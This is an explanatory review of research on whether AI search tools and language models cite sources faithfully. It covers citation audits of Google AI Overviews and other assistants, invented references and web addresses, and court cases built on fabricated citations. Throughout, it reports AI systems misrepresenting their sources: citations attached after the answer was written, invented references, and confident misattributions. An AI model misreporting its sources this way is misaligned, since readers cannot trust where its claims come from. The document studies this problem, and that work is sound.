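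Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. An early layer appears to mark the name where it occurs in the document, and the model carries this mark over to the same name in the question. Many attention heads and MLPs in later layers then contribute to the decision whether to cite. Disrupting one of these heads removed more than 60% of the citation effect, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

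The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important, although one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites may depend on a shallow process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. In another test, amplifying the components that promote citations restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

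However, they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. Their relevant documents also contained the name in the question and their irrelevant ones did not, so matching names would reliably tell them apart. A useful test would be a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Khan and Bhuyan's cartoon example comes close to this in another model. The cartoon passage already mentioned the Joker, but the model cited it only after it also contained words from the answer, so a matching name was not enough, at least in that case.

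### The right document but the wrong passage

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) introduced FullCite, a method that requires a model to name a document after each claim and quote the supporting passage word for word. The quote helps readers find the relevant sentence in a long document. The table gives results for two models using prompting alone. The F1 score, here out of 100, falls if a model cites wrong items or leaves out right ones.

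| Questions | Qwen3-8B, document | Qwen3-8B, passage | Gemma-3-12B, document | Gemma-3-12B, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 33.9 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| Biomedicine | 58.1 | 6.2 | 36.6 | 28.8 |
| 32 expert fields | 56.4 | 5.6 | 42.2 | 16.0 |

Both models found the right document more often than the right passage. Finding the passage is harder because each question came with only about two to five documents on average, while a document contains many possible passages. Some failures were copying errors. When the software replaced slightly inaccurate quotations with the closest match in the cited document, Qwen's passage score on general knowledge rose from 12.8 to 61.9. On the other two sets of questions, neither model scored much above 30 even with this correction.

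Position mattered too. Biomedical questions came with five documents on average, but 81.8% of the citations went to the first two.

On general knowledge, the method that scored best for both documents and passages wrote the answer first and then looked for matching text. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, because the model never used the cited text to write the answer. A developer who chose a method by these scores alone would get citations that never show where the answer came from.

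### Which agent introduces the error

Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports, often divide the job among several agents. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. An error can enter at any stage and pass from one agent to the next.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used 20 research tasks to find where unsupported sentences originate in three open-source systems. They first sampled sentences from each agent and checked them against the material that agent had received. They then traced unsupported sentences in the final reports back to their origin.

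| System and agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q, orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q, researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q, searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent, orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent, reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit, orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q also has a separate planner, but none of the errors in its final reports started there. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes the plan, and a reporter drafts the chapters one at a time.

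In AI-Q, the orchestrator made mistakes less than half as often as the researcher but received most of the blame. This is partly because the search for an error's source starts with the agent that wrote the final report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the orchestrator is blamed. The shares of blame therefore show which agent last had a chance to prevent the error, and probably understate how many problems began earlier.

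The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were claims that the agent's input did not support, and most of the others were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the reporter's internal notes instead of a web page. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than the division of labour, but they did not test the same system with different models. Their automatic labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

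Agents that dealt with one document at a time were the most reliable. Only 3.8% of the passages that AI-Q's searcher copied from web pages lost important context. Giving the orchestrator the searcher's passages instead of the researcher agent's notes raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Both gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

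### What laboratory set-ups miss about live search

In the experiments with planted falsehoods, the page was known to be wrong, but on the live web the page may be right and the model's memory out of date. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a finding that when a model's memory conflicted with retrieved text, the model was right 47.4% of the time, so a model that always trusted its memory over the page would often reject a correction. Pages can also disagree with each other, and if the model simply picks one, the reader doesn't see the disagreement. *BlindToChange* summarises earlier research in which models given contradictory Wikipedia passages rarely mentioned the inconsistency.

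Most of the citation experiments also supply the passages in advance. Khan and Bhuyan turned off their agents' searches so that every model received the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the effects of wording a query badly or stopping the search too soon. For 186 of the 499 questions in one of their datasets, all five passages came from the same document, so the model had hardly any choice of source.

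A live agent may also have to overcome its own earlier mistakes. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) puts a model's previous wrong answer into the conversation and varies the search results separately, to distinguish the effect of the answer from that of the evidence. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) compares planted conflicts with those that arise during agents' search tasks. Such comparisons matter because, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, earlier research found that results from planted conflicts do not reliably carry over to real retrieval.

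The tests of whether a model used the page it cited are also hard to apply to commercial search assistants. The largest model in Abbas and colleagues' experiment had 14 billion parameters, and their method of comparing probabilities needs figures that the leading commercial models don't provide. An outsider can paste an altered page into a chatbot's input, but usually can't alter the pages that its search tool fetches. Outsiders can still check whether the cited pages support the answer.

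## Audits of citations in AI search

To audit a search assistant, researchers ask it real questions and compare its answers with the pages it cites. They need no access to the model and no control over its search. Most audits follow the same steps:

1. Collect a large number of answers along with their citations.
2. Split each answer into separate claims.
3. Download the cited pages.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the pages support each claim.

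Suppose an assistant cites a county archive page and a parking guide for its reply that the Dunmarrow Bridge is made of steel, opened in 1931 and carries 9,000 vehicles a day. The archive page gives the material and the date, but neither source gives a traffic count, so one of the three claims is unsupported.

Auditors make choices at every step, and published rates of unsupported claims range from 11% to more than 50%.

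### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are short answers, with links to sources, that Google places above its ordinary search results. A version of Google's Gemini model writes them, and more than two billion people see them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected Overviews for 40 days in March and April 2026. Each day they ran trending US searches in a fresh browser with no history. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the 55,393 searches, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

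Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its Overview cited.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Vaguely supported | 4.4% | An end time for the 2026 Oscars, which a cited page gives for the 2025 ceremony |
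| Sources disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 on one cited page and 2023 on another |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the cited pages describe a flyby |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival, but no cited page mentions AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers count as unsupported. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the Overviews and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

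The audit may have counted some supported claims as unsupported, because the researchers did not download pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the cited links. If a YouTube video was the only source for a claim, Grok would have found no mention of it. Xu and colleagues therefore counted the contradicted and unmentioned claims in Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

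That assumption is too generous, even by the audit's own definitions. If one cited page contradicts a claim that a video supports, the sources disagree, and the audit still counts that as a failure. Reclassifying only the unmentioned claims would give 6.7%.

Another error occurs when a cited page changes before it is checked. On climate searches, which were mostly about the weather, the cited pages appeared to support only 48.2% of claims. Google takes current temperatures from a live data feed, but the researchers' software often visited the cited weather page hours or days later, when it showed a different temperature. Grok then marked the claim as unsupported, even though it may have been correct when Google displayed it. Claims about school closures had the same problem. Only 128 of the 7,583 Overviews were in the climate category, so correcting for the weather would probably lower the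 overall rate of unsupported claims by less than one percentage point.

Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. They had chosen 20 verdicts of each kind, so only 20 were "clearly supported", the verdict Grok gave to 85% of all claims. They disagreed with one of these 20. That is too few cases to rule out that Grok labelled a substantial number of unsupported claims "clearly supported". Grok also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of Overviews when it split them into claims, so nobody checked those facts against the sources.

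Many searches trended on more than one day, so the researchers could compare Overviews for the same search. When a search produced an Overview on two successive occasions on different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. On average, only about 16% of the links cited on either day appeared on both. Some of this variation is due to news rather than random sampling, but a user who checks the links one day still learns little about which links someone else will get on another day.

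### Accurate citations and suitable sources

Seo and colleagues compared ten models from five companies in March and April 2026. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and home repairs. They chose subjects that require expertise and where businesses have an interest in influencing the answers. Every model got the same short instructions, with no guidance on how to cite or which sources to prefer.

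The researchers could judge 761,495 citations, using GPT-4o-mini to compare the text around each citation only with the page it linked to. In 24.5% of cases, GPT-4o-mini did not find the main claim anywhere on the page, and the researchers call these citations "fabricated". In another 6.1%, the page contained related material, but the answer put it in a different context. These two groups make up the 30.6% of citations that failed on fidelity.

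This definition leaves out contradictions. On the five-level scale, a claim that the page contradicts scores 3, and the researchers count only scores of 1 and 2 as failures. They reason that a contradicted claim still appears on the page in some form, but this doesn't help a reader who relies on the answer. Contradictions are rare, so including them raises the failure rate only to 31.7%. Also including exaggerated claims, which score 4, raises it to 38.8%.

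A "fabricated" claim may still be true. Grok correctly gave the numbers of layers in YOLO, an image-recognition network, but cited a tutorial that doesn't contain them. The numbers came from the original research paper. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 had not died, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The citation got the lowest score because the figure isn't on the page. But the page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, or 0.6%, which implies that 99.4% survived. Rashkin and colleagues' test allows the reader some reasoning, so the number would probably have passed, though not the opinion that GPT-5 added to it.

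The researchers also found that 27.1% of the citations led to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The rate was 38.3% for medical, legal and financial sources and 21.1% for the rest.

| Company | Failed on fidelity | Unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
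| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

The companies whose models chose the most suitable sources were also the ones whose models reported those sources least accurately. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media, while Claude Haiku 4.5 took 12.8% from official institutions and 31.8% from blogs and social media. One possible reason for the pattern is that a blog post often answers a question directly, while a model has to piece the answer together from a government report or a research paper. The audit didn't test this explanation, and the pattern is based on only five companies.

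Seo and colleagues report that the company that developed a model accounts for 88% of the variance in fidelity and 96% of the variance in suitability among the ten models' average scores. The company is a much weaker predictor of whether a particular citation is good. Across individual citations, differences between models explain only about 9% of the variation in fidelity scores and about 4% in suitability scores, so most of the variation is between citations by the same model.

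The researchers attribute the differences between companies mainly to their search systems, but part of the gap in fidelity may come from how the audit collected the text. Anthropic and Google return the passage that belongs to each citation. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity only place a marker in the answer, so the researchers took two sentences around it. Those sentences may include a claim the citation wasn't meant to support. This can't be the whole explanation, because Google's models failed more often than Perplexity's.

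Of Perplexity's two models, Sonar failed on fidelity in 34.1% of its citations, while Sonar Reasoning Pro, which reasons before answering, failed in 18.0%. The reasoning model's sources were no more suitable than Sonar's. In xAI's pair of models, reasoning improved neither fidelity nor source suitability.

An answer with many citations is likely to contain at least one bad one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on fidelity in only 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer. If failures were independent and every answer had that many citations, the share of answers with at least one failure would be

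1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 = 83%.

The actual share was 62.9%. It is lower because the number of citations varies and failures may cluster in certain answers. When the researchers also counted unsuitable sources and pages whose purpose didn't fit the question, 71% to 96% of answers had at least one flawed citation, depending on the model. The paper's abstract and detailed results give the maximum as 96%, but its introduction gives it as 90%.

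### Health questions

A later audit of AI Overviews, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker support for medical answers. Its 3,611 questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing models. The researchers sent the questions to Google over three days in September 2026 and received an Overview for 96.4% of them.

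The Overviews contained 24,060 statements, including headings and conversational remarks. Factual statements with no citation made up 20.8% of the total. For another 10.9%, the researchers couldn't open at least one of the cited pages and found no support in those they could open. That left 12,175 statements to score. HallOumi, a publicly available classifier for checking text against documents, classified 47.1% of them as supported by the cited pages. One unsupported statement advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

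HallOumi was too strict. When people checked 100 statements, they considered 67 supported. HallOumi had accepted 51 of those 67, as well as 3 of the 33 that people rejected. If the true share of supported statements is p, HallOumi should therefore accept a share of

(51/67)p + (3/33)(1 − p).

Setting this equal to 47.1% gives p = 56.7%, the researchers' corrected estimate. The margin of error is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the estimate relies on only 100 checked statements. An evaluation by the company Oumi, featured in the *New York Times*, used the same classifier on AI Overviews and found that 67% of statements had support.

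Overviews with no citations were most common where a wrong answer could do the most harm. They made up 17.6% of answers to questions that the researchers classed as high-risk, which include possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. Much of this pattern came from long questions and conversations with several turns, and it was weaker among short, single questions.

### Finding the source of a quotation

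Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The journalists gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked each tool to identify the article, its publisher, its date and its web address. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries across the eight tools. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, and they graded the answers by hand.

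The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity answered 37% incorrectly, and Grok 3 answered 94% incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses, and it never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often.

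Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In those cases, a tool might have been unable to find the article and should have said so. Agreements with publishers didn't guarantee correct identification. The *San Francisco Chronicle* belongs to a group that has a partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from that newspaper.

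The 60% measures how often the tools failed to identify an excerpt's source, not how often their claims were unsupported. A tool could answer a question about the news correctly, cite an article that fully supports the answer, and still be unable to trace an excerpt from a different article. Early AI search tools did often credit the wrong publication, as DeepSeek did for 115 of its 200 excerpts. The journalists ran each query once and warn that repeating it would probably produce different answers.

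### Why the rates differ

The two audits of AI Overviews differed widely even on health. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in 74 health Overviews, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated 56.7% about five months later. Google may have changed its system in the meantime, but the audits also differed in nearly every choice of method that affects the rate.

| | Overviews for trending searches | Ten models on Stack Exchange questions | Overviews for health questions |
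|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge assessed | One fact | The text around one citation | One statement |
| Compared with | Every page the answer cited | The one page behind the citation | The pages cited for the statement |
| Pages the researchers couldn't read | Counted as giving no support | Left out | Mostly left out |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | GPT-4o-mini | HallOumi |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 30.6% | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction |

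The questions differed in difficulty. About half of the trending searches were about sport, and a typical search was two or three words long. The health questions averaged 44 words and often required advice for a particular patient. Agnoli and colleagues found that support fell from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex, so difficulty explains part of the gap but probably not most of it.

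What an audit counts can change the failure rate much more. Suppose an assistant answers that the Dunmarrow Bridge opened in 1931 and cites an archive page, a parking guide and a hotel page, but only the archive page gives the date. If the audit checks each claim against all the cited pages together, the one claim is supported and the failure rate is 0%. If it judges each citation separately, two of the three fail, a rate of 67%. If it counts answers with at least one bad citation, the rate is 100%.

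Researchers can confuse the share of statements that lack full support with the share of responses that do. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2025 evaluation of medical answers by Kevin Wu and co-authors found that between 50% and 90% of statements lacked full support. Seo and colleagues describe the same study as finding this for up to 90% of responses. The first description makes the models look far worse, because a response lacks full support if even one of its statements does.

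Longer statements are also harder to support in full. The health Overviews averaged 283 words and about seven statements, so many statements probably contained several facts. If a statement contains three facts and each has an independent 95% chance of being supported, the whole statement has an 86% chance. This is still far above 57%, so longer statements can't explain the whole gap either.

The definition of failure matters as well. The next table recalculates the two largest audits from their published verdicts.

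| What counts as a failure | Overviews for trending searches | Ten models on Stack Exchange questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only a contradiction | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| The researchers' own definition | 11.0% | 30.6% |
| Anything short of clear or full support | 15.4% | 38.8% |

Even the same kind of mistake can pass in one audit and fail in another. Xu and colleagues accept an end time for the 2026 Oscars as vaguely supported, although the cited page gave that time for 2025. On the scale used for the ten models, a claim that comes from a different context on the page is misattributed and fails.

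How an audit treats unreadable pages can raise or lower its failure rate. Xu and colleagues in effect assume that such pages support nothing, which makes Google look worse. Seo and colleagues drop these citations and argue that their failure rates are therefore underestimates, because forums and blogs are the hardest pages to download. This is a good reason to expect more unsuitable sources among the missing pages, but not to expect that models report those pages less accurately. Seo and colleagues collected 1,271,046 citations and could judge only 60% of them. The failure rate on fidelity would be 18% if all the unjudged citations were faithful and 58% if none were.

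The health audit excludes a statement if one of its cited pages is unreadable and none of the others support it. If another cited page supports it, the statement counts as supported. Statements with an unreadable page can therefore only raise the support rate. If the excluded statements were counted, HallOumi's figure would be between 39% and 56%, depending on what the unreadable pages contained.

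Once a page changes, the earlier version is lost unless someone saved a copy. The weather pages were easy to spot because more than half of the claims in the climate category seemed to fail. A correction to a news article or a new price in a shop would affect only a few claims and could easily go unnoticed. Saving each page during the search would solve this for outside auditors, unless the assistant read an older copy from its search index.

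The judges differ in strictness. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three human judges on 90.5% of 200 fidelity verdicts. HallOumi agreed with people on 81% of 100 statements, and when it disagreed, it was usually too harsh. Each audit used a different judge on different answers, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between the audits' results comes from the judge. Running one judge on the answers from all three audits would help, but this would also require saved copies of the cited pages.

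Comparisons within a single audit are more reliable than comparisons between audits, because a judge that is too strict will usually raise every model's failure rate. The ranking could still be distorted if the judge scores one model's style more harshly, or if the researchers extract the text differently for different companies.

### Answers that match a false source

All these rates measure whether the cited pages support an answer, so an answer of 1932 that cites the misprinted guidebook would count as supported. Comparing the answer with several cited pages can reveal such an error, but only if one of them gives another date. The conflicting dates for *Good Grief* were discovered because the Overview cited pages with both. If it had cited only the page with the wrong date and repeated that date, Grok would have found clear support.

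Additional citations don't necessarily add evidence, since several pages may repeat the same misprint. In the news test, search tools often linked to copies of an article on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the original. A reader who sees links to both the copy and the original may take them for independent reports.

The health audit is the only one of the three that also measured accuracy. For each HealthBench question, doctors had written a list of points a good answer should include and errors it should avoid. GPT-4.1 scored the Overviews against these lists. For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, and 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. For example, an Overview could recommend checking a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

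Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate (correlation 0.01), and Overviews without any citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with them. To explain this, Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the cited pages may be outdated or differ from medical consensus. Gemini may also answer largely from memory, or write the answer first and then look for matching pages.

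The experiments on citation faithfulness make the last two plausible, but this audit can't test them. It also doesn't show how many statements were both supported and false, because the researchers compared scores for whole answers. Most of the accuracy points the Overviews lost were for omissions, which have no citation to check. On short, single questions, better-supported Overviews scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.06.

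Correct answers can also have bad citations. Seo and colleagues asked ten models a question about vitamin A in fish oil, and all ten gave essentially the same answer. All six citations from the two Claude models were faithful to their sources, but six of the seven from the two Gemini models and eleven of the thirteen from the two Perplexity models failed.

Better sources should make a supported answer more likely to be true. Two audits differ on whether AI Overviews use better sources than ordinary search, but their results are closer when both compare Overviews with the first five search results. Xu and colleagues report that Overviews cite more credible sites than the first page of results, but about half of the links on that page led to social media and similar sites. Compared with only the first five results, the Overviews' sources were very slightly less credible. Agnoli and colleagues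 also used the first five results, and found that the pages cited for health questions scored somewhat lower on four of six quality criteria.

A citation can mislead even when the claim is true and the page supports it. Suppose an assistant recommends a product based on a review by someone who earns a commission on each sale, and doesn't mention the commission. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a check for such cases. It reports a problem only if the source has a relevant interest, the answer adopts the source's claim, the interest affects how a reader should take that claim, and the answer doesn't disclose it. If evidence on any of these points is missing, the case remains unresolved. They tested the check only on artificial records, so it is unknown how often live search assistants leave out such an interest.

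## References that do not exist: counts and cases

The audits of AI search judged pages that the researchers could open. Even the citations that the audit of Stack Exchange questions called "fabricated" led to real pages, which someone had to read and interpret. Other citations point to a work or web address that does not exist. Searching a catalogue is often enough to expose an invented reference, but catalogues are incomplete, so an obscure report may be real and still unlisted.

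### How a model assembles a reference

If a user asks a model without retrieval for an article about the Dunmarrow Bridge, it might cite J. Hartley, "The Building of the Dunmarrow Bridge", *Journal of Bridge History*, 1987. The name is plausible for an English engineering historian, and the title and year are plausible for such an article, but nobody ever wrote it. In pretraining, the model learned to predict each token of references written by real authors. The training loss does not measure whether a newly generated reference matches a single real work.

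Sampling rarely garbles a reference to a famous paper, because thousands of training texts repeat the same authors, title and year, which makes the correct continuation by far the most probable. An obscure work may appear only once or twice, and sampling can garble its title even if the model has learned it fairly well. If the title has ten tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it will write the whole title correctly in only 35% of runs. Most of the incorrect versions would still look like titles.

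### Thirteen models in forty fields

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models give references that do not exist. They asked 13 models from different companies for references in 40 areas of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30. Their software searched for each title in DBLP (a computer science bibliography), in Google Scholar and on the open web. It counted a reference as invalid if no title it found was more than 90% similar, based on how many characters differed. It did not check authors or years, so a real title with the wrong authors passed.

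| Model | Invalid references |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.9% |
| ByteDance UI-TARS 1.5 | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% |

Software classified about half of the 331,809 references as invalid. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and agreed with the software on 392. They also checked 400 that it had classified as valid, and all of them were real.

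The rate of invented references rose with the publication year the models gave, from 27.6% for works dated 2000 to 98.8% for works dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to be mentioned in other texts, and many appeared after the models' training data ended. Real references also recurred across repeated runs more often than invented ones, and the most frequent were famous papers such as the one that introduced U-Net, an image-analysis network. Both results fit the explanation that models invent references mainly where they have learned little from their training data.

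These figures don't show how often a researcher would get an invented reference in ordinary use. The prompt required a fixed number of references, so a model that could produce only six real references on a subject still had to supply ten. Averaged over the models, the rate was 80% for digital libraries but 29% for research on language processing. Grok's rate in artificial intelligence was 100%, mostly because it made up references by combining the example papers in the prompt. The models are also more than a year old.

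The rates combine runs with and without web search. Search made no consistent difference, which is surprising because a model with search can copy references from the results instead of inventing them. However, the researchers turned search on through a gateway, and they warn that this may not have activated the companies' full search systems.

### Asking a model to check

Xu and colleagues also gave each model 100 references, half of them valid, and asked one at a time whether each was valid. The average score was 38%, while random guessing would have scored about 50%. Only ERNIE did better than guessing. It scored 56% by rejecting almost every reference: all 50 invalid ones and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

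Random guessing would score about 50%, so ignorance alone does not explain a score this far below it. The invalid references may have looked more convincing than the real ones, or the test may have counted unusable replies as errors. In either case, a model classifying a reference as real was poor evidence that the reference existed.

A California lawyer relied on such approval in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 appeal. He used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, as James Mixon recounts in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false, and some of the cases didn't exist. The opposing lawyers also missed the errors, and the court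 found them.

### What reaches print

Xu and colleagues ran their software on 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight conferences on AI and computer security to count invalid references. It flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references. Sixteen assistants spent a month searching for the flagged references by hand and found that most were real works or ordinary websites. The other 739 were invalid, with 603 untraceable and 136 containing seriously wrong details.

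The rate is about one reference in 3,000, compared with one in two when models supplied the whole list. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% each year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

A bad reference doesn't prove that a model wrote it. The share of papers with invalid references was already close to 1% before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A paper at a 2022 security conference cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from the proceedings of a 2021 conference, but those proceedings contain no such paper. Sixteen other papers cited a real article, AugMix, under the wrong title. The researchers traced this error to the "cite" button on the website OpenReview, which supplied the wrong title.

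Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, allow for such errors by tracking the overall share of references they can't match, rather than classifying each reference. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four large archives of papers. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as normal human and software error and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

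A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University searched for individual fabricated references instead, and found far fewer. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the team identified 4,046 among 97.1 million verified references in the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice the team's total for the whole period.

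The two methods err in different directions. Topaz's group left out doubtful cases by counting only references it could identify as fabricated. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured would include the effect of any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match, such as more citations of publications that the databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, because they accept a reference if its title exists, even if the other details are wrong. They also found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models. This makes models a likely cause of much of the rise, but it doesn't show that a model produced any particular reference.

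Fabricated references became more common in both audits. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports them in one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

An invented reference becomes harder to detect once other authors copy it. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers cited it consistently. Their method would therefore miss an invented reference that several papers had copied consistently.

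### Dead links and addresses that never existed

A web address can fail because the page has disappeared since the search system indexed it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguish these dead links from invented ones. Their software requests each cited address and, if the request fails, checks whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages, ever saved a copy. They count the address as invented if it didn't.

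They tested ten systems on 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Here are six of them.

| System | Failed to load | Once real | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
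| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |

The two columns on the right probably reflect different causes. A link that was once real probably came from an outdated search index. None of the failed links from GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o had an archived copy, which suggests that these models generated some addresses instead of copying them from search results. The samples were small, though, and GPT-4.1's 5.4% is only 18 addresses.

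Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). The difference comes from one agent, Gemini's, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average for ordinary search.

The Wayback Machine's archive is also incomplete. If a real page vanished before it was saved there, the method counts its address as invented. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that blocked their software, but gaps in the archive raise the rates.

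In the correction step, three models had access to urlhealth, a small program that performs the same check. The models answered 435 questions from experts and could test their web addresses and replace the broken ones before finishing. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These final figures leave out addresses that the program couldn't classify, often because a site blocked it or required payment. Such addresses made up 10% to 20% of all those the models proposed. When the researchers opened 600 of them in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, the program missed dead addresses amounting to about 2% of all those Claude proposed, which is more than Claude's headline rate of 0.8%.

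The urlhealth program also helps only if the model acts on the result. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still broken. Even if every address worked, that would show only that the pages exist, because a model could replace an invented address with that of a working page that has no information about the claim.

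### A custody dispute over a dog

Courts sometimes investigate where a false reference came from, so their rulings are unusually good evidence. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints one such ruling, issued by the California Court of Appeal and dated March 5, 2026. A man had asked for shared custody of a dog, Kyra, after separating from his partner. The partner's lawyer opposed him by citing "Marriage of Twigg (1984) 34 Cal.3d 926" for the principle that custody decisions must consider the parties' emotional well-being.

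The case *Twigg* does not exist, and its citation leads to a criminal case. But the man's own lawyer copied it into the draft order she prepared after the hearing, and the court commissioner signed the order. The man's side did not point out that the case was invented until the appeal. The partner's lawyer replied that *Twigg* was genuine and added two more citations and a decision date, all false. She did not admit that the case did not exist until the court told her to supply a copy.

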